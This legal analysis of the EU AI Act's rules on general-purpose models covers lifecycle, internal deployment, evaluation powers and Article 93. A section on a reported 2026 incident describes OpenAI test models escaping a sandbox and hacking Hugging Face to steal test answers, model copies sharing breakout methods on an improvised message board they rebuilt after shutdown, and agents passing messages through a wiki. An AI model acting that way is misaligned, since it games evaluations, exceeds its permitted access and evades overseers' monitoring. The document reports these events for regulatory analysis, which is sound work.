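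OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" and that the details about training data also apply to all later releases in its lifecycle. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) state the same about those models. OpenAI thus presents GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 as two models despite their shared series number, and it follows the Commission's lifecycle concept in treating later releases of each as part of the same model. Under the Guidelines, this is correct if each model had its own large pre-training run, but an outsider cannot tell whether it did from the statement about modification alone.

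Models already on the market by August 2025 get two extra years to comply, and the Commission applies this extension to the model's entire lifecycle. Clifford Chance infers that a provider could argue that it keeps the later deadline even if it modifies such a model after August 2025. A company that heavily trains an old base model could therefore benefit from calling the result the same model, because this would postpone its duties, though only until August 2027.

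The rules for other companies create an incentive to stay just below the indicative one-third threshold. A company modifying the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model could use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold, and still fall short of one third. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests a similar tactic for high-risk systems, in which a company might steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it and then argue that it has not made a "substantial modification", even where the effect is the same.

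Distillation is the most useful route for a company that wants to keep training freely. The company could sell only the small student model in Europe and keep the large parent model on its own servers. The sale brings both within the Act if they count as one model, but if they are separate, the sale does not bring the parent onto the market, and the company can go on training the parent. The Guidelines are least clear on whether the student and parent are one model.

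### Is the pre-training run the right place to draw the line?

The Act has a different rule for high-risk AI systems. A substantial modification produces a "new" system that needs a new conformity assessment, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains. Whether a modification is substantial depends partly on whether it changes the system's intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no such purpose, as Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025). In their view, there is also no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

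The study proposes comparing the models' behaviour instead. A regulator could compare what the two models can do, or how each answers the same questions. Where full testing would take too long, it could predict the change from the fine-tuning method, the compute or the amount of data. The study leaves the threshold open as a legal and political choice. A behavioural test could reverse two of the answers in the example. The heavy reinforcement learning run might produce a new model, while a student model that closely imitates its parent might count as the same one. The Commission's test is cheaper and gives a company an answer before it trains, but it can miss the changes that matter most for safety.

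The line between a model and the system around it is also unclear. Sun, Parker and colleagues (*Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found fewer and less developed definitions of "AI model" than of "AI system". They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds components such as an interface. This helps distinguish retraining a model from adding a filter or changing a system prompt. It does not settle when further training produces a new model, because every round of training changes the parameters.

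In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT, partly over the personal data used to train the model behind it. OpenAI added disclosures and the service returned, but the data may have remained embedded in the model. Similarly, an enforcement order that only takes a chatbot offline would leave its developer free to continue training the model behind it.

### How firm are the Guidelines?

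The Guidelines do not bind courts or providers, so a provider may follow its own reading of "model" and defend it in court, though the Commission may open a case in the meantime. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) argues that the Guidelines resolve an ambiguity in the Act in a way that leaves out powerful biological models. On lifecycle, by contrast, the Commission reads the Act broadly and extends its own reach. A court may be wary of this reading if the Commission fines a company over a version it has not released, because a penalty needs a clear legal basis.

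The Commission does not appear to have revised the Guidelines in 2026. In May, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offered only the version of 18 July 2025, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still cited the 2025 text in October. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the Guidelines, but it describes the 2025 content, so the dates are probably mistakes. The Commission can amend or withdraw the Guidelines whenever experience with providers, new technology or a court ruling makes that necessary, and it could restore the one-third test for a provider's own training without new legislation.

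## Does use inside the company count as placing a model on the market?

OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the company released it. Anthropic gave its employees several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still training the model, and more employees started using it as training went on. Pistillo, who collects these cases in his chapter on internal deployment, also cites a May 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. During that time, a developer can use its strongest model to build the next one. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, has already made Gemini training more efficient.

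If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the duties in Articles 53 and 55 start on the day employees get access, and the exclusion for development before release (Article 2(8)) ends that day. Since the Commission treats everything a provider later does to a model as part of one lifecycle, the rest of that model's training would also come under the Act. For a model like Opus 4.6, that would include the late stages of the original training. If internal use does not count, a company could use a model internally for years and build several successors with it, with at most a duty to notify.

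California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. The AI Act contains no such provision, so lawyers have to base the argument that it covers internal use on definitions and a recital.

### From internal tool to marketed model

Pistillo's main argument for covering internal models has four steps:

1. A company that wants useful work from a model connects it to other components, such as an interface, a code repository and computing resources. The result is an AI system. The definition in Article 3(1) makes no distinction between a company's own staff and outside users.
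2. By giving its staff the system, the company puts it into service. Article 3(11) expressly includes supply for the provider's own use in the Union, for the system's "intended purpose", which is whatever use the provider has in mind.
3. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, in addition to any duties for the system.

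The argument is strong for AI systems. A research agent with access to code and chips is plainly an AI system, and the ordinary meaning of "own use" includes use inside the company. The argument would not bring a model under the Act if engineers only run it in isolated tests, without building it into a working system. Pistillo accepts that gap but thinks it is small, because a model without tools and permissions is of little use.

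The argument that internal use counts is much weaker for models than for systems, because for models it depends on Recital 97. A recital can explain what placing on the market means, but it cannot extend it. Article 2(1)(a), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, still uses "putting into service" only for systems. If legislators had wanted the internal use of a model to count, they could have added a few words there.

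Whether the recital explains the Act's text or extends it depends on Article 3(10), which requires a supply for use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. Internal use can meet the "supply" requirement, since Article 3(11) shows that a company can supply something for its own use. The "market" requirement is harder to meet, because few people would call a company's own offices a market.

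Pistillo also considers an argument that does not depend on the system. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation also covers use in a trader's own business under that term. On that basis, giving a model to staff in the Union for the company's own work would place the model on the market. He doubts that this argument would succeed, because it leaves almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and he seems to be right.

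He adds that excluding internal models would have the perverse result that the Act covers internal tools built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones. This overstates the problem, because the Act would still cover a tool built on a general-purpose model as a system. The company would escape only the model duties, but those are the ones that deal with systemic risk, so the argument still has some force.

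### The exemption for internal processes

Recital 97 also contains an exemption, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the model duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

A model that summarises the minutes of staff meetings would normally qualify for the internal-use exemption. A model that screens job applicants would not, because it affects their rights. A model that checks every customer request to a chatbot for abuse would also not qualify if the company could not run the chatbot without it. It is harder to judge a model used to help build the next one. AlphaEvolve made Google's data centres more efficient, but Google ran data centres before AlphaEvolve existed, so it is useful rather than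 essential. A company whose researchers work faster with an internal model could argue the same. That argument would be less convincing if the company's next product depended on training data that only the internal model could produce.

The exemption may not matter for frontier models, because under the sentence that follows it, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", given the harm they could do. This naturally means that the exemption does not cover such models, and the European Commission adopted that reading in its questions and answers on general-purpose models. Under that reading, a model inside its provider's own system counts as placed on the market unless the use is purely internal and non-essential, nobody's rights are affected, and the model has no systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP will normally fail the last condition,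 whatever the company uses it for.

The European Commission's Guidelines of July 2025 are less clear. Their examples of placing on the market include a model that a company uses for internal processes, if these are essential to a product or service for third parties or affect the rights of people in the Union. The example no longer includes the condition about systemic risk, and the Commission's FAQ on the Guidelines repeats it without that condition. A developer could argue that the Commission has narrowed its position. The Commission could reply that these are only examples, and that the Guidelines separately quote the rule on a provider's own systems without any exemption. I would not read much into the omission, but a developer that relied on it would have a fair complaint if the Commission then opened a case.

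A developer has a stronger argument that the model is not a general-purpose AI model as the Act defines it. Article 3(63) excepts models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and Recital 97 limits the exception to models used for that "sole purpose". A model used only for research on its successor fits this exception better than a flagship model that is still being trained. If it is not a general-purpose AI model, it cannot be one with systemic risk, so the Commission cannot rely on Recital 97's statement that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.

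The Commission would answer that the exception covers only use *before* placing on the market, and that building the model into a working internal system places it there. This is circular, because whether the use came before placing on the market depends on whether the use itself counts as placing, and the text doesn't resolve that. In practice, the words "sole purpose" will often settle the matter, since companies rarely limit a good model to one team. Once the legal department drafts contracts with it, or engineers use it to fix bugs in a product, research is no longer its only purpose. A developer that kept the model strictly within its research group would have a much stronger case for the exception, and use within that group matters most for training.

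The Commission's reading would also require a company to reveal a model it had not announced, because Article 53 requires a public summary of the model's training content. A court might conclude from this awkward result that the legislature was not thinking of internal models. It could also rely on the word "relevant" in Recital 97 to apply the duties on risk and security, but not those that make sense only for a model with outside users.

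The Commission has a reasonable case that a frontier model has been placed on the market if staff across the company use it in the Union, but a doubtful case if only researchers use it.

### Models made only for science

Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. This slightly supports reading the Act to cover internal use, since companies would have less need for the exclusion if internal research never triggered the Act. The support is only slight because the exclusion also matters to a university that shares a research tool with others.

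A frontier model will rarely qualify for the research exemption because its developer usually trains it for many tasks and plans to sell it. Under Recital 25, a system that does not qualify stays within the Act even if someone uses it for research. Recital 109 would also exempt people who merely use a model for scientific research, but Pistillo rejects that reading because a recital cannot widen an article.

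He leaves open a possible loophole. The exclusion in Article 2(6) refers to systems *or* models, so a company might build a dedicated research system around an ordinary general-purpose model and claim the exclusion for the system alone. If that worked, the model could be exempt too, because Recital 97 covers the model only through the system.

The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which draws a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product and process-oriented research is done to develop a product or improve its manufacture, and can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. He derives two tests from this, the scale of the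 work and its purpose.

Some AI safety research passes both. Researchers train "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw such as a hidden harmful behaviour, to study how the flaw arises and whether safety training removes it. In interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers, OpenAI trained models with most of their weights forced to zero to make their workings easier to follow. By contrast, using reinforcement learning to fix weaknesses in a current product, or using chips more efficiently, would be product-oriented.

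Pistillo acknowledges weaknesses in the analogy. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, describes scientific research broadly, with no size limit. Purpose is also hard to pin down, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises his earlier memorandum, accepts that the Commission might count AI projects as large as the Collider as scientific research.

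Article 2(6) also has no quantity that could serve as a limit the way tonnage does for chemicals. A tonnage limit makes sense because more of a dangerous substance usually means more exposure. Training compute would be the obvious candidate for AI models, but the legislature used it only to identify systemic risk.

These difficulties hardly matter for a research agent that helps build the next commercial model. The agent serves a product under the purpose test, and at a frontier company it works on a scale far beyond a laboratory experiment. The developer's best argument would be that under the GDPR, even privately funded technological development can count as scientific research. But the AI Act treats product-oriented research separately, so a court would have good reason not to adopt the GDPR's broader concept.

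### Staff in Paris, servers in Texas

Article 3(11) requires own use "in the Union", and Article 3(10) requires use "on the Union market". If an engineer in Paris sends a request to a model on a server in Texas, it is unclear where the use takes place. Pistillo treats the wording as unsettled, but gives access for staff in EU offices as an example of own use in the Union. The example is sensible, because a paying customer in Paris would be on the Union market even if the servers were in Texas.

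Points (b) and (c) of Article 2(1) go further. Point (b) covers deployers established or located in the Union, which could include the European staff of an American developer. Point (c) covers providers and deployers abroad if people use the system's output in the Union, for instance when a research agent in Texas produces results that colleagues in Paris work with. But both points concern systems. The model is also covered only if the company puts the system into service, and a system that runs only for staff in Texas is not in service in the Union just because someone in Paris reads its results.

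| Who uses the internal model | Does the Act cover the system? | Is the model on the Union market? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in Paris, through servers in Texas | Very likely | Arguably, through Recital 97 |
| Staff in Texas, who send results to Paris | Arguably, under Article 2(1)(c) | Probably not |
| Staff in Texas, to run a service sold in Paris | Arguably | Open |
| Staff in Texas, with no link to the Union | No | No |

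It is unclear whether a model in Texas is on the Union market when a company uses it internally to provide a service sold in Paris. In the European Commission's example of internal processes, the words "in the Union" follow the reference to people's rights and may not apply to processes that are essential to a product or service. The Commission could therefore argue that the model is on the Union market if it checks every request from European customers. The Commission would still have to show that the model was supplied on the Union market, as Article 3(10) requires.

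An American developer could avoid most of this by blocking its European offices from using the internal model until launch, which would disrupt little if its researchers work elsewhere. A developer with its research staff in Paris would have to move them to avoid it, so this reading of the Act would constrain European companies most.

### What could the AI Office order?

If a model in internal use is on the Union market, the Commission has the same powers over it as over a released model. The AI Office also has separate powers over AI systems built on such models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, rewrote Article 75 to give the Office exclusive authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. The exceptions include systems related to regulated products.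 This authority covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same group, and a developer using its own tool meets that condition. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, these provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026.

Under the new articles, the AI Office can:

- order a company to give access to its systems, explain them and keep relevant data;
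- inspect business premises in the Union, copy records and question staff;
- order the company to take the measures needed to comply, once it has found a breach;
- prohibit or restrict putting a system into service on a national market, or withdraw or recall it, after notifying the national authority;
- impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

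For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, the maximum penalty would be €5 million a day. Recall can include disabling a system, so in principle the AI Office could make a company switch off an internal research agent.

It is hard to find a rule that the agent breaks. According to the European Commission's FAQ, systems outside the prohibited, high-risk and transparency categories face no requirements, and the Commission estimated when it proposed the Act that 85% of systems would fall outside them. An agent that writes training code is not in any obvious high-risk category, and the engineers who use it know that it is an AI. The Omnibus requires companies to support their staff's AI literacy, but a failure to provide staff training would hardly justify switching off the system.

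Article 55 contains the duty that addresses this danger, but it concerns models. The AI Office might argue that a duty to mitigate a model's risks is also an obligation "in relation to" the system built on it, and so enforce it through Article 75. This argument is unlikely to succeed, because Recital 31 of the Omnibus bases the Commission's authority over models on Article 88 and treats systems separately. The AI Office therefore has its firmest powers over systems, where the Act gives it less to enforce than it does for models.

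The AI Office would also need to know about the internal system. The Code of Practice asks signatories to describe in their model reports how they have used a model, including to develop other models, but this helps only if the company accepts that the model is covered. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the unit responsible for models with systemic risk is small, and that authority over systems adds to the Office's work. He cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

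If the AI Office overcame these obstacles and disabled a research agent on day 12 of the 42-day run in the earlier example, the chips would keep running. Engineers would have to watch for crashes and fix code themselves, or use an older model, and the run might finish a little late. Disabling the agent would have more effect during planning, when it may be designing and running experiments.

An order against the internal model could have the greatest effect in post-training, if that model writes the training examples or scores the new model's answers. That part of the work would stop until the company found a replacement. The company could lawfully use another model or human graders, because the order would apply to the internal model, not to the training. If the order covered only the Union, researchers in Paris would lose access to the internal model while their colleagues in Texas kept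 using it.

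## Can the Commission inspect a model that is still being trained?

To justify stopping a training run, the Commission would need evidence that the run is dangerous, and usually only the developer has that evidence. The Commission can request documents and information (Article 91) and evaluate the model (Article 92). An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt it to do either (Article 90). These articles refer to a general-purpose AI model or to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", but don't specify whether that model must already be on the market.

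Article 92 does not expressly allow the Commission to evaluate models before release, nor does it rule this out. The press has sometimes treated the point as settled. For example, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported the day after the powers took effect that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", a plainer endorsement of duties during development than anything in its earlier questions and answers. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers over a model that its developer is still testing.

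### Asking for documents

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* points out that the Commission can also ask for any additional information in competition cases, where a request can cover hundreds of thousands of documents, including drafts. The scope is wide, but a request has to relate to a duty that the provider might be breaching.

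Before a model is released, the Commission's safest basis for requesting information is the company's duty to notify it of a large training run. If the Commission suspected that a company was hiding such a run, it could ask how many chips the company had reserved, for how long, and how much compute it expected to use. Without that power, the Commission could not check whether companies notify when they should. It would learn the size and schedule of the run from the answers, but not what the model can do.

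Questions about dangerous capabilities are harder to justify. If the duties in Article 55 begin at release, a developer does not have to evaluate the model before then, so the Commission has no compliance to assess. The Commission could still learn a good deal by asking about models the company has already released. If the company keeps released and unreleased weights on the same servers, questions about how it protects the released ones will cover both. The Commission can also ask about further training of a released model, because it treats that training as part of the model's lifecycle. A new pre-training run has no such link to a released model. A developer could refuse to describe it, but would risk a fine if a court later sided with the Commission.

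The exclusion for research and development in Article 2(8) is a weaker defence against a request for information under Article 91 than against an order to change the training, because answering questions does not affect how a company trains. The same is true of notification, but there the Commission can also rely on the wording of Article 52, and Article 91 contains nothing comparable.

The Commission also depends on what the developer knows and chooses to write down. Orrick notes that the Act gives the Commission no direct power to interview a model provider's staff or inspect its premises. The AI Office's newer inspection powers concern AI systems and premises in the Union, so officials could not use them to enter a data centre in Texas and inspect a training run.

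### Testing the model

An evaluation would give the Commission its own evidence. Article 92 allows one on either of two grounds, after the AI Office has consulted the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at Union level from models with systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

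For this purpose, the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Christoph adds that the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

The compliance ground has the same weakness as a request for information, because it depends on a duty that already applies. It is also slow, because the Commission must first request information and find the answers insufficient.

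The systemic-risk ground is more promising for a model in training. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach, so it need not settle when the duties in Article 55 begin. The model only has to be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and it is presumed to be one once its training compute passes the threshold, which happens on day 12 of the 42-day run in the earlier example. The purpose of early notification also supports reading this ground to cover models in training, since there would be little point in warning the AI Office about a model it could not examine until customers were using it.

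A developer would reply that Article 92 gives the Commission access to a provider's model, and that it is not yet the provider of a model it has not released. The Commission could answer that Article 54 uses the word "provider" more loosely. The developer's better argument is that compulsory access is much more intrusive than a duty to notify. Engineers would have to set up a secure connection to an unfinished and commercially secret model, and outside experts might see its code. If the legislature had wanted to allow this during development, it could have said so, as it did for notification. The Commission's chances in court are probably somewhat below even.

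The Commission might avoid this dispute by arguing that the developer has already placed the model on the market by using it internally. In September it told MLex (2026) that internal use, "such as the testing done by OpenAI and Anthropic", might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. That goes further than the argument about staff across a company using a model for their work. Article 2(8) lists testing among the activities that come *before* placing on the market, so testing alone can hardly amount to it. The statement is also hard to reconcile with what the Commission told Soares, because if the duties run from the start of pre-training, it matters much less whether a test places the model on the market.

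Even with access, evaluators could test only an unfinished model. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. The AI Office could test one of these copies without interrupting the run. But a checkpoint from pre-training follows instructions badly, and some abilities appear only after post-training or once the model has tools. A test showing that a checkpoint could help someone design a pathogen would be strong evidence of danger, but the finished model might pass that test a month later even if the checkpoint failed it.

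### Alerts from the scientific panel

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 90* page does not mention the market. The systemic-risk conditions are especially relevant to a model in training, because a model can meet the compute threshold weeks before it is finished. After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter once it has informed the Board.

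An alert therefore does not enlarge those powers. If the Commission cannot demand access to an unreleased model on its own initiative, it still cannot do so after the panel raises a concern. But an alert would help the Commission justify an evaluation that it is already entitled to make.

The scientific panel would struggle to write a qualified alert about a model still in training. The alert must name a contact point at the provider, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. Outside scientists can test a public model themselves, but they learn of an unannounced training run only through leaks, company statements or clues such as chip purchases.

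The Commission has opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It has also opened a complaint tool for the public, and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model and think its provider is breaking the rules. The whistleblower tool is the most useful of these for a model in training, because insiders would know more about the model than the public and business customers, who have not yet seen it.

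### Getting evidence before the run ends

The Act sets no fixed period for answering a request, so suppose the Commission allows three weeks for a first request and two more for a follow-up. If the developer of the 42-day run notifies only on day 26, the first answers arrive on day 47, five days after pre-training ends. If it notifies two weeks before the run begins, the first answers arrive on day 7 and the second set on day 21. That leaves three weeks of the run to consult the Board, arrange access and run the tests, which would be very fast for a public authority.

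The unit responsible for this work had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team of that size could examine one suspicious training run closely, especially with outside experts, but it could not follow the training of every frontier model.

The Guidelines rely on a quicker method, close informal cooperation with developers during training, especially on models with systemic risk. This is meant to help developers comply and bring their models to market on time. A developer can show officials early test results without conceding that any duty applies, and officials can ask about matters that Article 91 might not cover. Christoph notes that companies that have signed the Code of Practice can expect more trust from the Commission and fewer requests than other companies. Because the cooperation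 is voluntary, it is likely to work worst with developers that have something to hide.

### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

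Virkkunen said that not every provider received the request about security, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. This informal cooperation spared them a formal request, at least for a time. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

Mätzler, who represents model providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests, and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. None of the published accounts mentions a question about a training run in progress. The questions about theft come closest, since a thief could take a model's weights before or after release.

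In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. These topics match those of August, so she was probably describing the same requests, not a new round. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations. According to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92.

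### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident shows how these powers work when an unreleased model causes harm. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well two models could carry out cyberattacks and had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, but they used a previously unknown software flaw to get out and then hacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

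One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a more powerful, unreleased internal research model, which OpenAI said was chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* treats Sol as a released product that was available in Europe. That was true by the time of the disclosure, but it may not have been true during the attack. DW reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July, and the intruder spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, 11 and 12 July at the latest. Whether either model was on the market at that point could depend on a few days.

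#### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes certain harms, including death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. A break-in that exposes passwords and access keys could count as serious harm to property, but that is not obvious. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches.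 If that period began on 16 July, it ended on the day OpenAI made the incident public.

It is harder to say whether the reporting duty covers a model under test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the case probably falls outside it, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before release and the duty applies to providers of models on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

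If Sol was on the market, Herbosch and Bastians have the stronger argument, because OpenAI then owed the duties for Sol, and Sol took part in the attack, whatever the other model did. Küsters's argument would be much stronger if OpenAI had tested the unreleased model alone. Companies often test unreleased models alone, since they run their most demanding safety tests before launch.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, and nobody at OpenAI planned a test on Hugging Face. Uuk's point is a good reason to read the exclusion narrowly, but the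 definition does little to support that reading.

OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office. Its record on two similar incidents is less clear:

| Incident | What OpenAI's agents did | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Broke in to steal test answers | Yes |
| RubyGems, a software registry | Tried to exploit a security flaw, according to outside researchers; OpenAI could not confirm this | No, according to the Commission |
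| A dormant German-language wiki | Posted about 18,000 times in two months to pass messages to one another | Accounts conflict |

On the wiki, The Next Web cites a Reuters story in which the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* states that it had not. Euractiv infers from the pattern that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

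#### How did the EU find out?

高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. However, the unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public.

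Both accounts may be partly right. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026). Any private notice therefore probably reached Brussels between 16 and 21 July, when the public knew about the attack but not who was behind it.

This sequence shows how hard it is to stop a dangerous run by relying on documents. OpenAI's monitoring had not detected the break-in. Küsters, drawing on an August talk by OpenAI staff, writes that copies of the models had earlier used an improvised message board inside the company's own software to share ways to break out of the sandbox. OpenAI shut the board down, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. A request under Article 91 in early July could not have uncovered the break-in, because OpenAI did not know about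 it, but the right question might have revealed the trouble with the message board.

#### Could the Commission now examine the unreleased model?

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Act was fully enforced and that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission's powers over each version of a model may depend on whether that version is available in the EU, but the Commission declined to say which versions were. Benifei told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs, including access to models and independent evaluations, but lacks the political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately.

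The Commission can use Articles 91 and 92 without difficulty for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market. It can also ask for the logs of the July test, including the unreleased model's part in them, because nobody could judge Sol's behaviour or OpenAI's safeguards without knowing what the two models did together. Testing the unreleased model directly would be harder, because OpenAI could refuse access on the ground that it has never placed that model on the market. The Commission would then have to persuade the Court that Article 92 applies before release, or that OpenAI's internal use already counts as placing the model on the market.

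## What can the Commission order under Article 93?

Once the Commission has evidence that a model is dangerous, Article 93 is its main means of making the developer act. According to the text on the European Commission's website, it may make three kinds of request to providers "where necessary and appropriate":

- A compliance request asks the provider to take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (point (a)).
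- A mitigation request asks the provider to implement mitigation measures. It requires an evaluation under Article 92 that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level (point (b)).
- A market request asks the provider to restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it (point (c)).

Article 93 does not mention training. The Commission's compliance requests deal mostly with documents and copyright, and its market requests deal with supply, so a power to halt a training run would have to come from the words "mitigation measures".

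### Does a request bind the company?

Although Article 93 measures are called requests, a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one risks a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 164* page lists such requests among the means that should make the obligations "enforceable". Christoph accordingly describes Article 93 as a power to require specific actions.

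The European Commission's summary of the powers uses "requiring" for risk mitigation and "requesting" for restriction, withdrawal and recall. The difference probably has no legal meaning, since Article 93 uses one verb throughout and the same fine applies to all three kinds of request.

A request is therefore close to an order, but the Commission cannot carry it out itself. Article 93 does not let officials switch off chips or delete weights. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on how authorities police products, goes further by letting border authorities destroy a dangerous product or make it inoperable if this is necessary and proportionate (consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024)).

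Because a request has legal effects, the company can ask the EU courts to annul it under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The request stays in force during the case unless a court suspends it.

### The missing Article 55

Compliance requests cover Articles 53 and 54, but not the duty to notify in Article 52 or the duties on systemic risk, serious incidents and security in Article 55.

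The omission affects the Commission's current work. In August it asked developers how they protect their models against theft, which is a duty under Article 55. If the answers showed that a company kept its weights on poorly guarded servers, the Commission could not send a compliance request telling it to fix them. It would have three other options:

- evaluate the model, find a serious and substantiated concern, and then make a mitigation request;
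- fine the company for breaching Article 55, since Article 101 covers any infringement of the relevant provisions;
- restrict or withdraw the model, which would be a drastic response to a security problem and would leave the weights on the same servers.

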